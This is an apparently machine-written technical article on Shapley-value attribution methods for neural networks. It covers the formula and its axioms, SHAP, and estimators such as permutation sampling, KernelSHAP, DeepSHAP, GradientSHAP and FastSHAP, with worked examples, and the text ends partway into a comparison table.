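# Validity and reproducibility of Shapley-based attribution methods for neural networks

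## What a Shapley attribution of a neural network is

A Shapley attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input of a model, that together divide a single output of the model among its inputs. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players share what they earn together, and is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published it in 1953. Researchers apply the rule to many kinds of model. Neural networks are an obvious case because they perform a very large number of operations on learned parameters, and reading those parameters gives a person little idea of which inputs mattered. The best-known family of methods is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), and its most widely used software is the Python library shap.

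A network might take in sixteen facts about a loan applicant and output a probability of default. An attribution gives each fact a number, which is positive if the fact raised the output and negative if it lowered it. If a network has several outputs, such as one score for each class of image, the user first chooses which score to explain.

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, so each input contributes a separate term. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes this term as a reasonable attribution, but notes that it implicitly compares the input with zero. In a neural network, inputs interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing the joint effects among them.

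A simple way to attribute an output to its inputs is to remove the inputs one at a time and record how far the output falls. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a small example where this fails. A function returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and in this case both are. Hiding either input leaves the output certain to be 1, because the other is enough, so both inputs score zero even though nothing else produced the output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that an explanation has to consider every combination of hidden and visible inputs, so they turned to game theory.

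### Players, coalitions and the value function

Chen and colleagues introduce the game with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The employees are the players, and any subset of them is a coalition. The value function $v$ gives each coalition a number, here the day's profit. An employee's marginal contribution to a coalition is the profit with that employee minus the profit without them.

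In an attribution, a player is any unit that receives a number, such as a table column, a patch of an image, a word or a graph node. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, cuts a black-and-white photograph of 256 by 256 pixels into four large patches, which are the players. The coalition of patches 2 and 3 is the photograph with patches 1 and 4 blacked out, and its value is the network's output for that picture.

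Blacking out absent players is one of several ways to remove them. A network normally needs a complete input to run, so the user must replace the absent players' values. The replacements can come from a single reference input (a baseline) or from a set of reference inputs over which the user averages. With a baseline, the value of a coalition is the network's output for a hybrid input in which present players keep their original values and absent players take the baseline's.

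### The formula and its axioms

For a set $N$ of $d$ players, the Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that leaves out player $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of players in it. The term in brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to that coalition. The fractions are weights that add up to one, so the result is a weighted average of marginal contributions.

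In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) imagines the players arriving in random order, with all orders equally likely, and credits each player with the amount their arrival adds to the group's value. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all orders. The fraction in the formula, which weights each $S$, is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before player $i$.

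One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a left and a right glove together are worth one dollar and an unmatched glove is worth nothing. If one person owns a left glove and two people each own a right glove, the owner of the left glove completes a pair in four of the six possible arrival orders, all except those in which they arrive first, so their value is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair in only one order, when they arrive after the left glove and before the other right glove, so their value is 1/6. Removing players one at a time from the full group would give the owners of right gloves a value of zero, since either can replace the other.

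Four axioms lead to this formula. Additivity means that the attributions sum to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one, or in a network, the output minus the reference output. Symmetry means that two players receive equal attributions if they add equal amounts to every coalition that contains neither of them. The null player axiom gives zero to a player that adds nothing to any coalition. Under linearity, if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. (The names vary. Game theorists usually call the first of these efficiency, and both Shapley and Štrumbelj and Kononenko use "additivity" for what is here linearity.)

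No other formula satisfies all four. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the proof, which starts with games where a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every player in a chosen group $T$ and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ add nothing, so they receive zero. Those inside are interchangeable and their attributions must sum to 1, so each receives $1/|T|$. Every value function with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the attributions for every other game.

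### A worked example

Take a network with a single unit and two inputs, $f(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The input to explain is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). There are four coalitions:

- with neither player present, $f(0,0) = \text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$;
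- with $a$ alone, $f(1,0) = \text{ReLU}(1) = 1$;
- with $b$ alone, $f(0,1) = \text{ReLU}(0) = 0$;
- with both, $f(1,1) = \text{ReLU}(2) = 2$.

Two players can arrive in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 1 |
| b, then a | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The attributions are 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. They sum to 2, the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

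The simple games from the proof show where the halves come from. Of the 2 units of output, $a$ produces one alone. The other requires both inputs, and the formula splits it equally between them. Removing the inputs one at a time would have given 2 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, a total of 3 for an output of 2, because that method counts the shared unit twice.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each player is either in a coalition or out of it, so $d$ players form $2^d$ coalitions. The formula gives every coalition a positive weight, so someone who doesn't know the network's internals cannot safely skip any. The four patches of van Batenburg's photograph need 16 coalition values, twenty players need 1,048,576, and thirty need more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty players. Averaging over 100 background inputs multiplies the work by 100. If every pixel of the photograph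 were a player, the number of coalitions would have almost 20,000 digits.

No algorithm can avoid this amount of computation in general, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard, which computer scientists regard as harder than NP-hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends such hardness results to ReLU networks with a single baseline, where each coalition value requires only one run of the network. The difficulty therefore does not come from averaging over background data.

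These are worst cases, however, and some networks are much easier. In a linear model, a player's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so one coalition is enough. Boetius and colleagues use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Their algorithm groups coalitions and computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the marginal contribution within each group. It splits a group if the bounds are far apart, and can stop once they meet, without visiting the individual coalitions. It handled search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods for neural networks, which enumerated every coalition, but it may still have to visit every coalition in the worst case. For most networks of practical size, people therefore use estimates and seldom have the exact values to compare them with.

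### From Shapley to SHAP

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley asked what the prospect of having to play a game is worth to a player, and showed that three axioms determine the answer. There were three because his first axiom combined additivity and the null player axiom, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry. He assumed that players cooperate and can pass their winnings to one another. A network's inputs do neither, so only the arithmetic carries over, and a separate argument is needed to establish whether a "fair" share is also informative.

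Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the Shapley formula to single predictions of any classifier, including a neural network. They measured contributions relative to the expected prediction when all input values are unknown, giving every possible value equal weight. In their two-input example, the output is 1 with probability 3/4 when both inputs are hidden and with certainty when either is visible. The inputs split the difference of 1/4 equally, so each receives 1/8, whereas removing one input at a time had given each zero. They also explained two models' predictions for a woman travelling third class on the Titanic. The neural network gave her a lower chance of survival than a simpler statistical model did, and the attributions showed that this was because third class lowered the network's prediction much more. Štrumbelj and Kononenko stated that attributions describe what a model has learned,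 whether or not that is correct, and one of their test cases was a network that had overfitted random data.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington built on this work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which they presented as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. They then introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where they observed that six existing methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each player present. Three of the six already used Shapley's formula. The others were LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through a network's layers.

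Lundberg and Lee's central theorem is that Shapley values are the only explanations of this kind with three properties. Local accuracy is another name for additivity. Missingness means that a player absent from the input being explained gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a player adds at least as much as before to every coalition, the player's attribution does not fall. SHAP values are the Shapley values when the value function is the expected output given the values of the present players. Because that expectation is hard to calculate, they also proposed simpler approximations, such as treating the inputs as independent.

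Lundberg and Lee's theorem is false as stated. They held that symmetry follows from consistency and can be left out, but van Batenburg gives a counterexample in a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam. In the worked example above, for instance, a rule that always credits $a$ first and $b$ second gives 1 to each. It satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but it is not the Shapley value. Van Batenburg proves that the result holds when symmetry is restored as a fourth condition. The weights printed in the 2017 theorem are also wrongly indexed, so the formula requires the factorial of −1 when all players are present. The version earlier in the same paper is correct.

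Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) raised a broader objection in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. The many ways to turn a model into a game give very different attributions, which in their view makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little too strong, because the theorem does determine how to divide the output once the value function is fixed, although it doesn't determine which value function to use.

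### Estimation error, validity and reproducibility

Evidence about Shapley attributions answers three separate questions, and a good result on one is easily mistaken for a good result on another.

Estimation error is the difference between an estimate and the exact value it approximates. The exact value is called the estimand, and the procedure that approximates it is the estimator. In the worked example, sampling a single order of arrival would give either 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, which is off by half a unit on each input. More sampling reduces this kind of error.

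More sampling does not help if the estimand is the wrong quantity for the reader's purpose, which is a problem of validity. If the baseline in the example changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the exact attributions become 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, because $a$ no longer differs from its reference value. Sarpong and Commey call a similar two-input case "disagreement without error", because each answer is correct for its own comparison. A reader can also misuse a correct attribution. Under the original baseline, $b$ has an attribution of 0.5, but removing $b$ would lower the output by 1. Similarly, a large attribution to an applicant's savings does not show that saving more would get the loan approved, because the calculation changes only the network's inputs, not the applicant's circumstances.

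An attribution is reproducible if another run, program or researcher would get the same numbers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that confidently refuses a loan. One SHAP run ranked the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three most important factors. A second run on the same trained network and applicant ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Fixing the random seed would make the two runs agree, but would not bring either closer to the exact value.

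Hwang and colleagues also treat the background data as part of the estimand, because a different set of reference applicants defines a different value function. Two research groups could compute exact values for the same network and applicant, get different results because they used different background data, and both be correct.

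## How the values are estimated

Black-box estimators of Shapley values run the network on a sample of coalitions and use only its outputs. Other estimators use the gradients or activations inside the network and need far fewer runs.

An estimator's bias is the gap between the exact value and its average estimate over many runs, and its variance measures how widely single runs scatter around that average. Sampling more coalitions reduces the variance but does not remove a bias that comes from the method itself. The error in black-box estimators comes mostly from variance, while the error in estimators that use the network's internals comes mostly from bias.

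The worked example from the previous section is a convenient test. For the network $f(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the exact attributions are 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows Shapley's picture of players who arrive in random order:

1. Draw a random order of the $d$ players.
2. Run the network on the baseline.
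3. Switch the players one at a time, in that order, from their baseline values to their values in the input. Run the network after each switch and credit the change in output to the player just switched.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each player's credits.

One order of $d$ players requires $d + 1$ coalition values. Each value except the first and last is used twice, once as the value after a player joins and once as the value before the next player joins. These values cancel when the credits are summed, so the credits in any order add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline.

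Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method draws separate orders for each player. As Chen and colleagues point out in their survey, this doubles the number of runs and loses exact additivity. But it lets the user draw more samples for the players whose contributions vary most, which is useful when there are many players and most contribute little or nothing.

The average over random orders is unbiased, and its random error shrinks as more orders are sampled. In the worked example, $a$'s contribution in a single order is 1 or 2 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5 around the exact value of 1.5. Averaging $m$ independent orders reduces this to $0.5/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. Other networks start from a different standard deviation, but it also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many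 orders.

Choosing the orders deliberately can improve on this rate. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes kernel herding, which picks each new order to complement those already chosen. Under certain conditions, the method's error shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

A simpler improvement is to follow every order with its reverse. In the worked example, the order "$a$, then $b$" and its reverse together give exactly 1.5 and 0.5. A single such pair gives exact values whenever players interact at most two at a time, as the shap documentation states and Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) prove in *Shapley Values*. If two players produce some output only when both are present, the one who arrives second gets the credit. Each is second in one of the two orders, so each gets half, as the Shapley formula requires.

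Averaging the credit from one order and its reverse can give the wrong values when three players interact. For example, $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$ with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros outputs 1 if all three players are present and 0 otherwise, so each should receive 1/3. In the order $a$, $b$, $c$, all the credit goes to $c$, and in the reverse order it all goes to $a$. The average is 1/2 for $a$, 0 for $b$ and 1/2 for $c$, and correcting it requires more orders.

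The shap library's permutation explainer uses these pairs and evaluates $2(d+1)$ coalitions for each. For an applicant described by sixteen facts, with 100 background applicants, that is up to 3,400 runs of the network per pair. One of its interfaces uses ten pairs by default, or 34,000 runs to explain one loan decision. (It can skip a run when the applicant and the background data share a value.)

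It is also possible to sample coalitions without drawing an order. To estimate player $i$'s attribution, pick a probability $q$ at random between 0 and 1, include each of the other players with probability $q$, and record the marginal contribution of $i$ to the resulting coalition $G$. The Shapley value is the average over $q$:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(G \cup \{i\}) - v(G)\bigr]\,dq$$

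In the worked example, $a$ contributes 1 if $b$ is absent and 2 if $b$ is present, so its expected contribution is $(1-q) + 2q = 1 + q$, which averages 1.5. The expected contribution of $b$ is $q$, which averages 0.5. Chen and colleagues call this method multilinear extension sampling. The formula also helps explain how GradientSHAP, described below, differs from the Shapley value.

### KernelSHAP

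KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates all the attributions at once by linear regression. It approximates the value function with an additive model, in which a coalition is worth a constant $\phi_0$ plus one number $\phi_i$ for each player present. With suitable weights on the coalitions, the best-fitting $\phi_i$ are exactly the Shapley values. Economists had already published an equivalent result in 1988.

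The weight of a coalition $S$ is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of the same size. With the four patches of van Batenburg's photograph, a coalition of one or three patches has weight 1/4, and a coalition of two has weight 1/8. Very small and very large coalitions weigh the most because they show the effect of a player almost alone, or of removing a player from an almost complete input.

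For the empty and the full coalition, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. This means that the additive model has to match those two values exactly, so they become constraints. KernelSHAP minimises

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} \pi(S)\,\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

subject to $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$. The second constraint is additivity.

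In the worked example, the constraints give $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_a + \phi_b = 2$. Two coalitions remain, $a$ alone with value 1 and $b$ alone with value 0, and each has weight 1/2. Substituting $\phi_b = 2 - \phi_a$ leaves

$$\tfrac12(1-\phi_a)^2 + \tfrac12(2-\phi_a)^2$$

which is smallest at $\phi_a = 1.5$, so $\phi_b = 0.5$. These are the Shapley values.

The fitted model predicts the network's output on individual coalitions poorly. It gives 1.5 for $a$ alone, where the network gives 1, and 0.5 for $b$ alone, where the network gives 0. An additive model cannot represent an interaction, so the regression splits the resulting error evenly between the two coalitions.

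The full regression still needs every coalition, so in practice KernelSHAP draws $n$ coalitions with probability proportional to $\pi(S)$ and fits the model to those. Each run of the network then contributes to every player's attribution. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution. If $z$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which players are present, then

$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right)$$

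Here $\hat A$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the sample, so its entries show how often each pair of players appears together, and $\hat b$ is the average of $z\,(v(z)-v(\emptyset))$. The fraction adjusts the values so that they sum to the required total. In the worked example with both coalitions equally represented, $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$ gives 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. These sum to 1 instead of the required 2, so the correction adds half a unit to each.

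Because $A$ depends only on the sampling probabilities, it can be calculated exactly without running the network. Covert and Lee used this to build an unbiased version of KernelSHAP, which estimates only $b$. In their experiments, however, the original had negligible bias and much lower variance, so they recommended keeping it. A linear value function shows one reason for the lower variance. The original recovers such a function exactly once the sample contains enough distinct coalitions to solve the regression, whereas the unbiased version's estimates still vary with the coalitions drawn.

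Strictly speaking, the original estimator is not unbiased. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that a sample can always be too repetitive for the regression to have a unique solution, which leaves no well-defined estimate to average. They also prove that the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as Covert and Lee had conjectured, and give a formula for its spread.

With such a formula, a user can attach an error bar to each attribution and stop sampling once the error bars are small enough. Covert and Lee proposed a rule like this. Chen and colleagues warn that the remaining variance can still change the ranking of the players, and suggest stopping only when further samples are very unlikely to change it.

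### Better choices of coalitions

Covert and Lee also proposed running the network on the complement of every sampled coalition, the one that contains exactly the players the first leaves out. This paired sampling is the regression counterpart of reversing an order. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains why it works. Every value function splits into two parts:

$$v(S) = \underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\bigr]}_{\text{odd}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\bigl[v(S) + v(N \setminus S)\bigr]}_{\text{even}}$$

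The odd part of the value function changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and the even part stays the same. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. In the even part, a player's contributions in any order and its reverse cancel, so its average contribution is zero.

In the worked example, the odd part is −1 for the empty coalition, 0.5 for $a$ alone, −0.5 for $b$ alone and 1 for both. Whichever player arrives first, $a$ adds 1.5 and $b$ adds 0.5. Both orders now give the exact answer, so the difference between them came entirely from the even part. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves that paired sampling separates the two parts in the regression, so the even part no longer affects the estimate. Mayer and Wüthrich show that paired KernelSHAP, like paired permutation sampling, is exact when interactions involve at most two players.

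Pairing each coalition with its complement does not always help. If the even part of the value function is constant, the value of a coalition determines the value of its complement, so half of the runs add no information. Covert and Lee could guarantee an improvement only for value functions that meet a certain condition, and *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition for its own family of estimators.

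Another improvement changes how often coalitions of each size are sampled. KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, which Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call a heuristic choice. With twenty players, it draws coalitions of one player about five times as often as coalitions of ten. Musco and Witter's alternative, Leverage SHAP, samples by leverage score, a standard measure of how much a data point matters to a regression because few others resemble it. They prove that a coalition's leverage score is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. The scores for each size therefore add up to 1, so the method can pick a size between 1 and $d-1$ with equal probability, then a random coalition of that size. It adjusts the regression weights to compensate. *Adalina* arrives at a compromise, making the probability of size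 $s$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$.

Leverage SHAP comes with a guarantee for a finite number of runs, which KernelSHAP lacked when Musco and Witter wrote their paper. (Later work supplied one for KernelSHAP too.) With a number of coalition values on the order of $d\log d + d/\epsilon$, the fit is very likely to be within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the best possible one. The attributions then satisfy

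$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive model fits the coalition values. The guarantee is therefore weaker for networks whose inputs interact strongly. Musco and Witter combine leverage scores with paired sampling and avoid drawing the same coalition twice. In their tests, which used tree models with known exact values, this roughly halved the error of shap's optimised KernelSHAP.

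### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

All the methods described so far need more runs as the number of players grows. If each of the 65,536 pixels in van Batenburg's photograph were a player, a single pair of orders would take about 131,000 runs. DeepSHAP avoids this by passing attributions backwards through the network's layers, in one sweep for each background input. It builds on DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), which was designed for a single baseline (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*).

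DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the baseline, and records the difference at every unit. Write $\Delta x$ for the difference at unit $x$ and $C_{x \to t}$ for the share of a later unit's difference $\Delta t$ that DeepLIFT attributes to $x$. The ratio of the two is a multiplier:

$$m_{x \to t} = \frac{C_{x \to t}}{\Delta x}$$

A multiplier is like a gradient, but it describes the whole change from the baseline instead of an infinitesimal one. This matters when a ReLU's input is negative, because the gradient is then zero even if the unit's output differs substantially from its baseline value.

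For a linear layer, the multiplier is just the coefficient. For a function with one input, such as a ReLU that turns $x$ into $y$, the Rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. To get from the network's inputs to its output $z$, DeepLIFT multiplies along each path and adds up the paths, as in the chain rule of calculus:

$$m_{x_i \to z} = \sum_j m_{x_i \to y_j} \times m_{y_j \to z}$$

Here the $y_j$ are the units in the layer between. An input's attribution is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

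In the worked example, the sum $2a + b - 1$ rises by 3, from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the input. The ReLU's output rises by 2, from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The multipliers of the inputs are $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$ for $a$ and $1 \times 2/3 = 2/3$ for $b$. Both inputs change by 1, so their attributions equal their multipliers.

The exact values are 1.5 and 0.5. Each step was correct by itself, since the sum receives 2 units from $a$ and 1 from $b$, and the ReLU's only input must get all the credit for the change in the ReLU's output. The error comes from combining the steps. The Rescale rule applies the average slope of 2/3 to both inputs, but the slope in a coalition depends on which inputs are present. Adding $b$ to the baseline has no effect on the output because it only raises the sum from −1 to 0. Lundberg and Lee call the corresponding step of DeepSHAP a linear approximation.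 It is exact if no unit changes slope between the baseline and the input. With the baseline (1, 0), for example, the ReLU is active throughout and the Rescale rule gives the exact values, 0 and 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues saw that the Rescale rule can mislead and proposed a second rule, RevealCancel. It separates the positive contributions to a unit from the negative ones, treats the two groups as two players, and computes their Shapley values exactly. Their example is a small network that outputs the smaller of two inputs:

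$$\min(i_1, i_2) = i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$$

Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the baseline is zero. The output is 1, and neither input produces it alone, so the exact attributions are 0.5 each. Under the Rescale rule, the first input gets 2 through the direct path and −2 through the ReLU, a total of 0, and the second input gets the full output of 1.

RevealCancel averages the effects of the ReLU's positive contribution of 2 and negative contribution of −1 over both orders. The positive contribution raises the ReLU's output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. The negative contribution changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, an average of −0.5. This gives the correct attributions, $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ for the first input and $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ for the second.

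RevealCancel does not help in the worked example. Both inputs push the ReLU upwards, so the rule puts them in the same group and divides that group's credit in proportion to their contributions, which again gives 4/3 and 2/3. Shrikumar and colleagues also describe cases where they prefer the Rescale rule. If a unit stays below its threshold because its input is only noise, Rescale passes nothing back, whereas RevealCancel may give credit to the noise. For a network that classified DNA sequences, they got the cleanest results with Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer after them. Captum, another widely used library, supports only the Rescale rule, according to its *Algorithm Descriptions*.

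DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT from one baseline to a set of background data. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 version used the average background input as the baseline, and added exact Shapley values for max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of its inputs. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that for a non-linear network the averaging should come last. DeepSHAP should compute a separate attribution $\phi(f, x, x^b)$ for each background input $x^b$ in the set $D$ and then take the mean:

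$$\phi(f, x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x^b \in D} \phi(f, x, x^b)$$

The two procedures can give quite different results. Suppose the background data in the worked example consist of (0, 0) and (1, 0). The exact attributions are 1.5 and 0.5 for the baseline (0, 0) and 0 and 1 for the baseline (1, 0), so their mean is 0.75 for each input. The average background input is (0.5, 0), and the exact attributions for that baseline are 1 and 1. The totals also differ, 1.5 compared with 2, because the network's average output over the background data is 0.5, while its output for the average input is 0.

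With a single baseline, an input that equals its baseline value has a difference of zero and gets no attribution, however much it matters. Using many background inputs also avoids this problem. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed this with a network that classifies small photographs. With an all-black baseline, the black parts of a picture received almost no attribution, even where they were clearly part of the object. The black parts received a substantial share when 1,000 random training images were used as background data.

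In a second test, Chen, Lundberg and Lee varied the background data while explaining a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. His age and sex had large attributions when the background data came from the general population. When the data came from other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more.

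Other methods reduce the bias but are slower or less flexible. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP) passes a probability distribution through the network for each coalition size, instead of a single difference. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, it is less biased than DeepLIFT but needs up to about $d^2$ evaluations. Shapley Explanation Networks restrict the architecture so that each unit has only a few inputs, which makes its Shapley values quick to compute. The attributions are exact if the network has a single hidden layer, but such networks predict less accurately. Deeper networks give biased attributions, for the same reason DeepLIFT does.

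### Why a correct sum is not enough

The Rescale rule's attributions of 4/3 and 2/3 add up to 2, as additivity requires, but each differs from the true Shapley value by 1/6. In the minimum example, the rule's attributions of 0 and 1 also have the correct total, but each is off by half of the network's output.

Additivity is a single equation. In the worked example, 2 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 100 and −98. With sixteen inputs, fifteen of the attributions could take any values as long as the sixteenth made up the difference.

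Most of these estimators also satisfy additivity by construction. DeepLIFT enforces it at every unit, and KernelSHAP imposes it as a constraint. In permutation sampling, the credits from even a single order add up to the correct total, although those credits, 1 and 1 or 2 and 0, are further from the true values than the Rescale rule's. The sum is still worth checking because a wrong total from such a method reveals a fault in the software, but a correct total is no evidence that the method divided it correctly.

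### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP uses ordinary gradients, which deep-learning software computes for almost any network. It builds on Integrated Gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the effect of each input along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

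Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wanted to average this over many baselines without computing an integral for each. Their method, expected gradients, draws a background input $x'$ and a position $\alpha$ on the line at random each time:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

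Each draw needs one gradient, which covers all the inputs. Erion and colleagues developed the method for use during training, where they penalised a network for undesirable attributions, such as very different values for neighbouring pixels. One draw per training example at each step was enough because the errors averaged out over many steps, but explaining a single prediction takes many draws.

In the worked example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the network computes $\text{ReLU}(3\alpha - 1)$. The output and gradients are zero for the first third of the line. After that, the gradient is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. Averaged over the whole line, the attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, the same as the Rescale rule's. The two methods agree for any network with a single layer of non-linear units, but can differ in deeper ones. A single GradientSHAP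 draw gives attributions of either 0 and 0 or 2 and 1, which total 0 or 3 and never the correct 2, so GradientSHAP satisfies additivity only on average.

More draws bring the estimate closer to 4/3 and 2/3, which are the Aumann-Shapley values, not the Shapley values. Aumann-Shapley values extend Shapley's rule to games with infinitely many players. If we cut the change in each input into many tiny steps, treat every step as a player, and add the steps in random order, then at any moment all the inputs have covered about the same fraction of their change. The inputs therefore move together along the straight line.

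The Shapley value treats each input as a player that is added in one step. In the multilinear formula above, $q$ is the probability that another player is fully present, whereas in Integrated Gradients, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way every input has moved from its baseline to its actual value. Unless the network is linear or has some other special form, it responds differently to an input that is present half the time than to one that is always halfway. A halfway value may also be meaningless, for instance between two categories in a table.

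*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2019) calls Aumann-Shapley values fundamentally different from the SHAP values that DeepSHAP aims to estimate. Captum describes GradientSHAP as an approximation of SHAP values that assumes independent inputs and a linear explanation model between the input and the baselines. The example of the minimum function shows how much the linearity assumption can matter. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the second input is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to it, whereas the two inputs have equal Shapley values.

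### FastSHAP

FastSHAP trains a second network, the explainer, to output the attributions directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards each explanation takes a single run of the explainer. This makes FastSHAP an amortized estimator, meaning that the initial computation is spread over many explanations.

The explainer does not need exact Shapley values to learn from, which would defeat the purpose. Chen and colleagues' survey describes how FastSHAP instead uses KernelSHAP's regression as its training objective. With $\theta$ standing for the explainer's parameters, training minimises

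$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S \sim \pi}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

FastSHAP trains a single explainer to estimate Shapley values for all inputs. At each step, it picks an input $x$ and a random coalition $S$, and adjusts the explainer so that the sum of the attributions of the players in $S$ comes closer to what that coalition adds. A perfect explainer would output exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP solves the same problem from scratch for every input.

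Real explainers are imperfect, so their attributions may not add up to the correct total. FastSHAP divides the gap equally among the players. If the explainer gave 1.2 and 0.4 in the worked example, the total would be 0.4 too low, and FastSHAP would change them to 1.4 and 0.6. This correction always brings the attributions closer to the exact values overall, or leaves them unchanged, but it cannot fix errors in the differences between players' attributions.

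FastSHAP usually estimates conditional values, in which the stand-ins for absent players depend on the players present. These are hard to calculate, so another network, the surrogate, learns to predict the original network's output from incomplete inputs. Errors in the surrogate or the explainer can therefore affect a FastSHAP attribution. A trained explainer always gives the same attributions for a given input, but retraining it changes them slightly. To reproduce FastSHAP attributions, a researcher would need the same trained explainer as well as the same model and data.

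### The estimators compared

In the table, $d$ is the number of players and $B$ is the number of background inputs. Bias is relative to the quantity in the second column.

| Estimator | Estimand | Bias | Randomness | Cost of one explanation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Shapley values of any value function, usually marginal | None | Varies with the orders drawn | $(d+1)B$ runs per order | Outputs only |
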